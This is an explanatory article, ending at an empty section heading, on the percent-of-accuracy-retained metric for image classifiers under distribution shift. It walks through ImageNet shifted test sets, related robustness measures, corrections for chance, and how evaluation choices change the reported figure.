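# The percent of out-of-distribution performance retained: what it measures for image classifiers and where it misleads

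## Image classifiers and tests on shifted images

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar". Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy, which is the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy tends to fall when the new pictures differ in kind from the training pictures, such as drawings instead of photographs, or a chair lying on its side. The percent of out-of-distribution performance retained, or retained share for short, is accuracy on the differing pictures divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Its meaning depends on which pictures count as ordinary, how researchers collected the others, and what type of model they tested.

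### Accuracy and the ImageNet task

The usual score is top-1 accuracy. A classifier computes a number for every class on its list, and a prediction counts as correct if the class with the highest number matches the image's label. For a classifier $f$ and a test set $S$ of images $x$ with labels $y$,

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Some papers report top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right class anywhere among the five highest, and some report the error rate, which is 100 percent minus the accuracy. Accuracy without a qualifier means top-1 accuracy.

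Much of the evidence on shifted images comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. The standard task has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and a validation set of 50,000 images. Some classes are easy to tell apart, while others are very similar, like the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that most papers developed and tested their models on the validation set, so it serves as the test set in practice. Accuracy on this set is the base accuracy. In the paper's comparison, AlexNet, from 2012, reaches 56.5 percent, and the best model of 2018 reaches 82.9 percent.

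### Same labels, different images

Test images and their labels are in-distribution if they are drawn from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution, or shifted, if they are not. Nobody can write down the distribution of ImageNet photographs, so researchers judge by how people gathered the images, and their judgments differ. Recht and colleagues made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treat it as in-distribution, while *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts it as shifted. Counting it as shifted seems more useful for measuring robustness, because every model that Recht and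 colleagues tested lost accuracy on the new set, by far more than chance would explain.

Taori and colleagues also separate natural shifts from synthetic ones. In a natural shift, the images are unmodified but were collected differently or show different things. In a synthetic shift, a program alters existing images, for example by adding noise or blur.

In both cases the images change but the list of labels stays the same, so a sketch of a goldfish still has a correct label. Research on out-of-distribution detection deals with a different problem, in which the image shows something that isn't on the list. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for each problem. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs of known ImageNet classes and is scored by accuracy. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. For instance,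 ImageNet has a triceratops class, and ImageNet-O includes pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex. No ImageNet label is correct for these images, so the test is whether the model's confidence is low. A retained share can't be calculated for ImageNet-O because the model has no accuracy on it.

### The shifted test sets

ImageNetV2 is the shifted test set closest to the original ImageNet. Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had, and considered only uploads from a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the labels. The set has 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. The 95 percent confidence interval for a model's accuracy is therefore at most about one percentage point either way, which is small compared with the drops of roughly 11 to 14 points across the models tested.

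Two other sets replace photographs with artwork. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The team searched mainly Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers then filtered the results, and graduate students checked what remained. The makers of the original ImageNet had tried to exclude such images by asking for photographs only. ImageNet-R is limited to 200 classes for practical reasons. Renditions of a radiator are harder to find than renditions of a strawberry, and few annotators can tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

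ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019, *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*) searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, with the colour filter set to black and white, and deleted irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. The set is a natural shift under the definition above because Wang and colleagues collected the sketches independently of the validation photographs, although Liu and colleagues list it as synthesized. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two are not fully independent.

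ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, selected to include only images that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified. Its makers downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them and removed every image that either version classified correctly. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 images. The filter left 8,925, a second step that limited repeated kinds of confusion left 1,452, and students picked 80 clear ones from these by hand.

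Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned new photographs for *ObjectNet*. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomly assigned one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations. Of the 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers, 50,000 passed validation. They cover 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. The objects are near the middle of the frame with little in front of them, which makes the pictures easier than ImageNet's in that respect, but the odd poses, angles and backgrounds make them difficult. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid updating a model's weights on its images.

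*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set. Programs apply 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five severities each, giving 75 damaged versions of the set, with all 1,000 classes. The paper's score, mean corruption error (mCE), divides a classifier's errors on each corruption, summed over the five severities, by AlexNet's, then averages the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 percent, so it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on this weighting. Other papers report plain accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* averages it over 19 corruptions, the original 15 and four extra ones, so two numbers labelled "ImageNet-C" may measure different things.

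People handle several of these shifts far better than the networks do. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classified about 90 percent of ImageNet-A's images correctly. ObjectNet allows a less clear comparison between people and networks because, as Barbu and colleagues acknowledge, a small share of its viewpoints and rotations are hard for people too.

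### Architectures and training

Later comparisons involve convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, and ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that uses several features from networks newer than ResNet-50, are both convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It then applies self-attention, which updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from all patches, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer on. In the name ViT-B/16, B indicates the model's size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

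Either kind of network can be trained in any of the following ways. Supervised training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match human labels. It may use only the 1,000-class ImageNet, or start with ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. Self-supervised training uses no labels and instead sets a task whose correct answers come from the images themselves. One such method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides most patches of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them.

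Image-text training uses images paired with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to map images and texts to vectors in the same space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so training compared each image with 32,767 wrong texts.

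### From a pretrained model to a classifier

A self-supervised network produces numbers that describe an image, and CLIP produces similarities between images and texts, so neither is an ImageNet classifier yet. Researchers commonly turn such pretrained models into classifiers in one of three ways, which can give the same network quite different accuracies.

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled images from the target dataset. With CLIP, the researcher writes a short description of each class, and the text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors $t_1,\dots,t_{1000}$. CLIP then assigns an image with vector $v$ to the class whose $t_c$ has the highest cosine similarity to $v$. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training images.

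A linear probe uses the target dataset's labels to train a single linear layer on top of the frozen pretrained network. This layer computes a weighted sum of the network's features for each class. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on the target dataset. It usually raises base accuracy the most, but it also fits the model most closely to the kind of image in that dataset.

Published comparisons often change the architecture, the training data and the final training step together. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares four models of similar size. The supervised ViT and ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, both score 85.5 percent on the validation set. The CLIP versions, trained on 400 million image-text pairs and used zero-shot, score 67.0 and 66.3 percent. The architectures are fairly well matched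 within each pair, but the supervised pair leads the CLIP pair by more than 18 points before any shift. The data, the training objective or the lack of fine-tuning could explain that gap. The paper leaves out self-supervised models because they behaved much like supervised ones in early tests, perhaps because they also ended with supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet.

What counts as a shift also depends on the training data. Sketches and cartoons are a much larger shift for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs than for one trained on images from the open web. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model pretrained on about a billion Instagram images did better on ImageNet-R, but they did not attribute the gain to the method, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

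### The losses of one network

ResNet-50, with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, shows how much the size of the loss depends on the test set. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Points below base accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 | – |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 | 52.9 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 | 58.0 |
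| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 75.8 |

The score on ImageNet-A is near zero because its makers removed the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For ImageNet-C, Liu and colleagues report 23.3 percent, which is one minus the mean corruption error (mCE). That figure is not an accuracy, so it does not belong in the same column as the accuracies.

The subtractions for ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A also need care, because the 75.9 percent covers all 1,000 classes, including the easily confused terriers, and those three sets share only some of those classes. Taori and colleagues therefore restrict the ordinary test set to the classes it shares with the shifted one before they compare. Hendrycks and colleagues did the same for ImageNet-R. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1 percent of ordinary photographs of the set's 200 classes and 36.1 percent of the renditions. The loss is then 56.0 points,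 compared with 40.5 when the classes are not matched.

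## The share of accuracy retained, and how it differs from other measures

ResNet-50 loses 56.0 points on ImageNet-R and still has 36.1 percent left, because it starts at 92.1 percent. A classifier that started at 60 percent would have almost nothing left after the same loss. The retained share takes the starting point into account by dividing one accuracy by the other. For a classifier $f$, an ordinary test set $B$ and a shifted test set $S$,

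$$R(f)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}_S(f)}{\mathrm{acc}_B(f)}.$$

ResNet-50 retains 39.2 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet-R (36.1/92.1) and 83.4 percent on ImageNetV2 (63.3/75.9). A share of 100 percent means the classifier is as accurate on the shifted images as on the ordinary ones, and a share of zero means it gets every shifted image wrong. The share can exceed 100 percent, since a classifier can score higher on the shifted set.

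With $D$ for the absolute drop, $\mathrm{acc}_B-\mathrm{acc}_S$, the same formula reads

$$R(f)=100\times\left(1-\frac{D}{\mathrm{acc}_B(f)}\right).$$

In this form it is easier to see that a given drop costs a weak classifier a larger share than a strong one.

### Names for the ratio

The ratio has no agreed name. In object detection, where a model must find the objects in a picture as well as label them, it is called relative performance under corruption, or rPC. Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-YOLO*, give the formula and credit it to Michaelis and colleagues (2019):

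$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\bar{P}}{P_0}.$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the model's performance averaged over every corruption and every severity, and $P_0$ is its performance on the undamaged images. Azevedo and colleagues used 14 corruptions at five severities, so their numerator is an average of 70 scores. Michaelis and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, but the formula works with any score. With accuracy, rPC is the share of accuracy retained on corrupted images, written as a fraction.

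*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) calls the ratio the robustness score and computes it for image classifiers under each of 19 corruptions and five adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network err. Separate scores are useful because they can differ greatly within one network. One ResNet-50 in the paper, trained partly on adversarial images, kept 97 percent of its accuracy under JPEG compression and 15 percent in artificial fog.

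A third name is the Effective Robustness Ratio. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, of New York University, calculated it in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) by averaging a classifier's accuracies over several shifted test sets and dividing the average by the classifier's base accuracy. They named it later that year in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*.

The Effective Robustness Ratio is easy to confuse with effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues had defined two years earlier as a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that a trend line predicts from its base accuracy. Effective robustness is a difference in percentage points and depends on a collection of other models, while the ratio can be calculated from one model alone. Taori and colleagues also define "relative robustness", which is a difference too, despite its name. It is a model's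 shifted accuracy with some robustness treatment minus its shifted accuracy without it.

The phrase "% OOD performance retained" does appear in the literature as the name of a metric, but the metric is a different one. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, wanted to know whether the later layers of a network throw away information that would be useful on other datasets. They trained a linear probe on the output of every layer, using the labels of the other dataset, and compared two of the resulting accuracies:

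$$r=100\times\frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

In this formula, $a_p$ is the probe's accuracy at the penultimate layer and $a_m$ is the accuracy at the best-performing layer. Both are measured on the same out-of-distribution dataset, and the formula doesn't use base accuracy, as the paper acknowledges in its appendix. Most of the datasets have their own classes, such as 200 species of birds or 102 kinds of flowers, so they are not shifted versions of the original task.

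The two metrics can give very different impressions of a network. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the probe for one small convolutional network in the experiments was right on only 47.6 percent of the pictures, but the network scored 100 percent because no earlier layer did better. A deeper network of the same family scored 25.9 percent on the birds, with 6.9 percent accuracy at the penultimate layer and roughly 27 percent at its best layer. Neither score is a retained share in the sense used here, so comparing figures reported under that phrase requires knowing the denominator of each.

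### Points lost and errors added

The table below compares the retained share with three other ways to describe the same results. The first two rows are an example from Taori and colleagues, and the accuracies in the remaining rows are invented.

| Base accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retained share (%) | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 93.8 | 1.25 |
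| 90 | 76 | 14 | 84.4 | 2.4 |
| 90 | 72 | 18 | 80.0 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 38 | 12 | 76.0 | 1.24 |
| 99 | 98 | 1 | 99.0 | 2.0 |

Taori and colleagues compare two models to argue that shifted accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness. The second model is one point more accurate than the first on the shifted images, but it was ten points more accurate on the original images. They would call the first model more robust, and it also retains a larger share of its accuracy, 93.8 percent against 84.4 percent.

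The second model is more accurate on both the ordinary and the shifted images, and therefore on any mixture of the two, so the first model's higher retained share is not a reason to choose it. The share measures how much of a model's ordinary accuracy carries over to shifted images, not how accurate the model is on them.

Share and drop rank the classifiers in the third and fourth rows in opposite order. The classifier that falls from 90 to 72 percent loses more points than the one that falls from 50 to 38, yet it keeps a larger share of its accuracy. The drop gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 images, which is what matters to someone who has to deal with them. The share shows how large the loss is relative to the starting accuracy. Ranking by drop can also mislead, because a classifier with 10 percent base accuracy can't lose more than 10 points, however badly it copes with the shift.

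Researchers differ on whether to use the ratio or the absolute drop in accuracy, and sometimes a single team uses both. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures robustness by the absolute drop, on the grounds that industry generally does so, although the same team had used the ratio a year earlier. The paper calls the drop residual robustness, an unfortunate name for a quantity that is larger when the model is less robust. It still uses the ratio to work out whether training against one corruption helps against another.

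When a classifier is very accurate, it can retain a high share of its accuracy even though its errors multiply, as the last row of the table shows. A fall from 99 to 98 percent retains 99 percent of the accuracy but doubles the errors, from 1 to 2 per 100 images. A fall from 60 to 59.4 percent also retains 99 percent, but the errors grow only from 40 to 40.6 per 100 images. A person who has to find and correct each mistake would have twice as much work in the first case and barely more in the second.

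The factor by which errors multiply is

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{acc}_S}{1-\mathrm{acc}_B}=1+\frac{D}{1-\mathrm{acc}_B},$$

with accuracies and drop written as fractions. Compare this with the formula for the share, in which the drop is divided by $\mathrm{acc}_B$ rather than $1-\mathrm{acc}_B$. If two classifiers lose the same number of points, the one with the higher base accuracy will have the better share and the worse error factor. Each measure leans towards one end of the accuracy scale, and they lean in opposite directions.

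The measures can also disagree about real networks. In the raw accuracies that Feuer and colleagues list for a tenth of the ImageNet-C images, AlexNet falls from 56.5 to 23.1 percent and ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 73.3 to 42.4 percent. ResNet-34 is far more robust by the share of accuracy retained, which is 57.8 percent against AlexNet's 40.9. It is slightly more robust by absolute drop, losing 30.9 points against 33.4. But it is less robust by the growth in errors, since its errors multiply by 2.2 and AlexNet's by 1.8.

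ImageNet-C has a measure of its own for this purpose. Besides the mean corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative mean corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the relative error on one corruption is

$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)},$$

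and the final score is the average over the 15 corruptions. The quantity in each bracket is an absolute drop, so the relative mean corruption error amounts to the drop measured in units of AlexNet's drop. The word "relative" refers to another network, whereas a retained share is relative to the classifier's own base accuracy.

The accuracies of ResNet-34 and AlexNet give a rough idea of the effect, although they pool the corruptions instead of treating each one separately. ResNet-34 makes about 75 percent as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted images, but its drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images is about 93 percent of AlexNet's. The error ratio therefore suggests a larger gain in robustness than the drop does. Most of ResNet-34's 19.3-point lead on the corrupted images was already present on the clean ones, where it led by 16.8 points.

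### Comparable base accuracies

Dividing by base accuracy hides differences in base accuracy, so two models with the same score can differ in accuracy on the altered images. Laugros and colleagues made this point when they introduced the robustness score, and their results include an example. Their standard ResNet-50 and one of their adversarially trained versions both have a score of 0.78 on artificially brightened images. The standard network has a base accuracy of 73.3 percent and the other 69.4 percent, so their accuracies on the brightened images are about 57 and 54 percent.

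They therefore checked that two networks had comparable clean accuracies before comparing their scores, and in 2021 they applied the same rule to the absolute drop. Feuer and colleagues likewise recommend their ratio only for models with similar base accuracy.

Users of the share advise against relying on it to compare classifiers with different base accuracies. This is sound advice, but the share could add to the ranking only in those comparisons. If two classifiers have the same base accuracy, the one with the higher shifted accuracy also has the smaller drop, the larger share and the smaller growth in errors. All the measures rank the two classifiers the same way, and shifted accuracy does so without any division. The share is then only a convenient way to state how large the loss is.

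Nobody has fixed a limit on how far apart two networks' base accuracies can be before their shares stop being comparable, and the question is harder at low accuracies. In one of the comparisons by Feuer and colleagues, two networks have base accuracies of 14.8 and 15.1 percent and average shifted accuracies of 8.7 and 8.4 percent. Their shares, 58.8 and 55.6 percent, are fairly easy to compare. Two other networks in the same table have shares of 45.4 and 64.7 percent, a much larger difference, but their base accuracies are 11.9 and 16.7 percent. Although those accuracies are less than five points apart, the second network classifies 40 percent more ordinary images correctly than the first.

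### A threshold of 90 percent

Some researchers have used the share to decide whether a classifier counts as robust. In their meta-analysis, Feuer and colleagues call a classifier robust if it reaches at least 75 percent accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and keeps at least 90 percent of that accuracy under shift, either as a zero-shot classifier or with a linear probe. They chose this definition for simplicity and don't derive the 90 percent threshold.

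For natural shifts, they averaged accuracy over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The three models that passed, out of more than 200, were the largest CLIP model they tested and two similar image-text models, ALIGN and BASIC, whose reported shares were 98.2 and 97.3 percent. No model passed on corrupted and artificially stylised images. The best on those was EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network, which retained 81.9 percent. It was trained with the Noisy Student method, in which one network labels a huge set of images (here 300 million) and a second network of equal or greater size trains on them.

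The same EfficientNet shows how much the threshold depends on the denominator. Here are its results on the natural shifts beside those of CLIP ViT-L/14, from the raw accuracies in the paper:

| | CLIP ViT-L/14 | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (%) | 76.2 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 71.2 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 87.7 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 59.6 | 47.6 |
| ImageNetV2 (%) | 75.9 | 80.9 |
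| ObjectNet (%) | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Average of the five shifted sets (%) | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| Retained share (%) | 95.0 | 80.7 |

(The paper's summary table gives CLIP 93.8 percent, which doesn't quite follow from these accuracies. The difference has no effect on the verdict.)

The two models' average accuracies on shifted images differ by only 1.1 points, but CLIP passes the threshold comfortably and EfficientNet-L2 fails it by more than nine points. EfficientNet-L2 fails because it is more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If it had CLIP's base accuracy and its own shifted accuracies, its share would be 93.6 percent and it would pass.

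The verdict can be defended, because CLIP's accuracy is more even across ordinary photographs and the average of the shifted sets. That is a good reason to single it out when asking which kind of training produces such evenness. A high validation score that comes partly from patterns peculiar to ImageNet arguably shouldn't count toward robustness. But readers will tend to take "robust" to mean "accurate on shifted images", which is not what it means here.

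CLIP's average share of 95.0 percent also makes its pass look more secure than it is. Its shares on the individual test sets range from 78 percent on ImageNet-Sketch to 115 percent on ImageNet-R, and without ImageNet-R the average falls to 89.99 percent, just below the threshold. CLIP meets the accuracy condition by only about one point. With fixed thresholds, differences this small decide whether a model passes, so it seems better to report the accuracies and let readers set thresholds that suit their purpose.

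### Guessing, and the correction for chance

The condition on base accuracy does exclude one absurd case, a classifier that guesses at random. Picking one of $k$ labels at random gives an expected accuracy of $1/k$ on both ordinary and shifted images, so the retained share is 100 percent. Laugros and colleagues raise this objection to their own score, under which an untrained network would count as completely robust to every corruption.

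With 1,000 classes, the guesser's measured share would vary widely. On average, it would correctly classify 50 of the 50,000 validation images and ten of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, and chance variation in such small counts would typically move the ratio by a third in either direction. The same problem affects any classifier that is barely better than guessing.

The usual remedy is to subtract the accuracy of guessing, $c$, from both terms:

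$$R_c(f)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}_S(f)-c}{\mathrm{acc}_B(f)-c}.$$

If all $k$ classes are equally common, $c$ is $1/k$. For example, a classifier might separate two equally common classes with 95 percent accuracy but fall to 60 percent on shifted images. Its raw share is 63 percent. Chance accuracy is 50 percent, so the classifier has gone from 45 points above chance to 10, and its corrected share is 22 percent.

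A simple model explains why the subtraction makes sense. Suppose that a classifier knows the answer for a fraction $q$ of the images and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then $q+(1-q)c$, which gives

$$q=\frac{\mathrm{acc}-c}{1-c}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.9 on the ordinary images and 0.2 on the shifted ones. The factor $1-c$ cancels, so the corrected share is the ratio of the two values of $q$, or 22 percent. Real classifiers don't divide images into known and unknown ones. A network that can't tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier is guessing between two labels rather than 1,000, so the correction is too small for such mistakes.

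For ImageNet the adjustment makes little difference. Chance accuracy is 0.1 percent with 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50's share on ImageNetV2 stays at 83.4 percent to one decimal place. On ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, its share falls from 39.2 to 38.9 percent. The corrected share can also be negative, as it is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where the model's accuracy of 0.1 percent is below the 0.5 percent expected from guessing. For a classifier that guesses at random, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the share is undefined, which seems right because the classifier has no accuracy above chance to retain.

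$c$ is harder to choose when some classes are much more common than others. Suppose 80 percent of the medical scans in each of two test sets are healthy, and a classifier's accuracy falls from 95 percent on the first set to 84 percent on the second. The raw share is 88 percent. With a coin toss as the baseline, the corrected share is 76 percent. But a program that always answered "healthy" would be right 80 percent of the time, and against that baseline the share is only 27 percent. If the proportion of healthy scans also differs between the two test sets, the numerator and denominator need separate baselines.

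Harun and colleagues allow for separate baselines in another of their metrics, which they call ID/OOD alignment (ID stands for in-distribution). They subtract chance accuracy from both terms and then multiply the results instead of dividing them:

$$\mathcal{A}=(\mathrm{acc}_B-c_B)(\mathrm{acc}_S-c_S).$$

The guesser scores zero on this product, and a model must do well on both datasets to score highly. With 1,000 classes, the pair from Taori and colleagues would score 0.60 and 0.68, so the model that is better on both datasets ranks higher, as it should. However, the product doesn't measure how much accuracy a model retains. Ignoring chance, a model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 40 percent scores 0.36, and so does one that stays at 60 percent.

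Correction for chance is also used when something other than the images changes. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) gives a "chance-corrected retention" for classifiers transferred from one chest X-ray model to another. Despite the similar wording, such figures aren't comparable to shares of accuracy retained on shifted test sets.

### Which correct answers survive

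A retained share of 75 percent is easy to misread as "three quarters of the correct answers are still correct". It is a ratio of two totals, and the totals don't reveal which images are in them. Suppose that a classifier labels 100 clean images and then labels corrupted versions of the same images:

| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 54 | 26 | 80 |
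| Wrong when clean | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The classifier gets 80 clean images right and 60 corrupted ones, so it retains 75 percent of its accuracy. But only 54 of the original 80 correct answers, or 67.5 percent, are still correct. The other six correct answers are for images it got wrong when they were clean. Blur or noise can change an uncertain prediction from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, and in the retained share these gains offset some of the losses.

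With $n_{11}$ for the images that are right both times, $n_{10}$ for those lost and $n_{01}$ for those gained,

$$R=100\times\frac{n_{11}+n_{01}}{n_{11}+n_{10}},\qquad \text{image-by-image retention}=100\times\frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}.$$

The share of accuracy retained can't be lower than the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, and the two are equal only if no image goes from wrong to right. The two accuracies alone don't determine how many correct answers survive. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right before corruption and 60 after, it could have got anywhere from 40 to 60 right both times, so between 50 and 75 percent of its original correct answers survive. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 labels, and guesses afresh for each corrupted image, retains 100 percent of its accuracy but only about one in a thousand of its correct answers.

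The totals are enough to estimate how many mistakes to expect. But someone who replaces a camera and wants the system to keep giving the same answers would want to know that 32 images in the example switched between right and wrong, although accuracy fell by only 20 points.

The image-by-image figure requires two versions of each image. Feuer and colleagues point out that synthetic corruptions provide both versions, while natural shifts generally don't. A sketch of a goldfish in ImageNet-Sketch has no counterpart in the validation set, so we can't check whether the model classifies both versions correctly. For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, too, we can only compare overall accuracy with that on the validation set.

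Two video test sets that Taori and colleagues include are an exception, because the retained share equals the proportion of correct answers that stay correct. Both sets are made from series of neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person. The base accuracy is the accuracy on one chosen frame from each series. For the shifted accuracy, a series counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every frame. Since the chosen frame belongs to the series, a classifier that gets that frame wrong also gets the series wrong, so there are no gains to offset the losses.

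ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, tests the stability of a model's predictions without using the correct labels. Laugros and colleagues describe it as a set of sequences of slightly altered images, with a score based on how often the predicted label changes from one image to the next. A change from a wrong label to the right one counts against the model just as the reverse does, and a model that gives the same wrong label throughout a sequence gets a perfect score on it.

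## Choices that change the number

Two people can test the same network and report quite different retained shares, because each has to choose which classes count towards base accuracy, which shifted test sets to include, how to average the results and how to run the model. Some of these choices change the share by a point or less, while others change it by more than twenty points or reverse the ranking of two models.

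### Classes in the denominator

ResNet-50 retains 39.2 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet-R if the divisor is its 92.1 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Dividing by its 75.9 percent accuracy on the whole validation set gives 47.6 percent. The model's accuracy on ImageNet-R is the same in both calculations. The second result is higher because the whole validation set is harder than the part that covers the 200 classes, since Hendrycks and colleagues picked classes for which a wrong answer would be an egregious mistake.

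Feuer and colleagues did not match the classes in their 2022 meta-analysis, where the denominator is always accuracy on the full validation set.

The mismatch inflates some models' shares more than others. For ResNet-50, it multiplies the share by 1.21 (92.1 divided by 75.9). EfficientNet-L2 has a base accuracy of 88.3 percent, so the factor would be only 1.13 even if the model classified every ordinary photograph of the 200 classes correctly. For CLIP ViT-L/14, with a base accuracy of 76.2 percent, the factor could be as high as 1.31. A low base accuracy has more room to rise when the hard classes are removed, so unmatched shares tend to favour models with low base accuracy.

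The ratio also depends on which answers the model may give. If the test images cover only 200 classes, the evaluator can take the highest of the network's 1,000 class scores or ignore the 800 that can't be right. Ignoring them makes the task easier, so a fair ratio needs the same rule for the ordinary and the shifted images. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the image-text model BASIC, lists 1,000 classes for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. This suggests that BASIC chose among all 1,000 labels even where the images cover far fewer.

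In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with three lists of classes and averaged its accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The average was 26.6 percent with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 40.2 percent with 100 varied classes and 43.3 percent with 100 dog breeds. VGG-16's base accuracy on the 1,000 classes is 71.6 percent, so it retains 37.2 percent of its accuracy on that task. Dividing the 100-class average for varied classes by the 1,000-class base accuracy would instead give 56.1 percent.

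Using the shorter list for both accuracies removes that error, but the share still depends on the list. The same paper gives a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet 95.6 percent base accuracy and 50.5 percent average shifted accuracy on the 100 varied classes, a share of 52.8 percent. With 1,000 classes and the same four shifted sets, the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for ResNet-50 give 40.1 percent. The two teams may have used different copies of the network, but a difference of almost 13 points probably comes mostly from the number of classes. (Neither figure is fully matched. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A share only 35 classes with the list of 100.)

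### Shares above 100 percent

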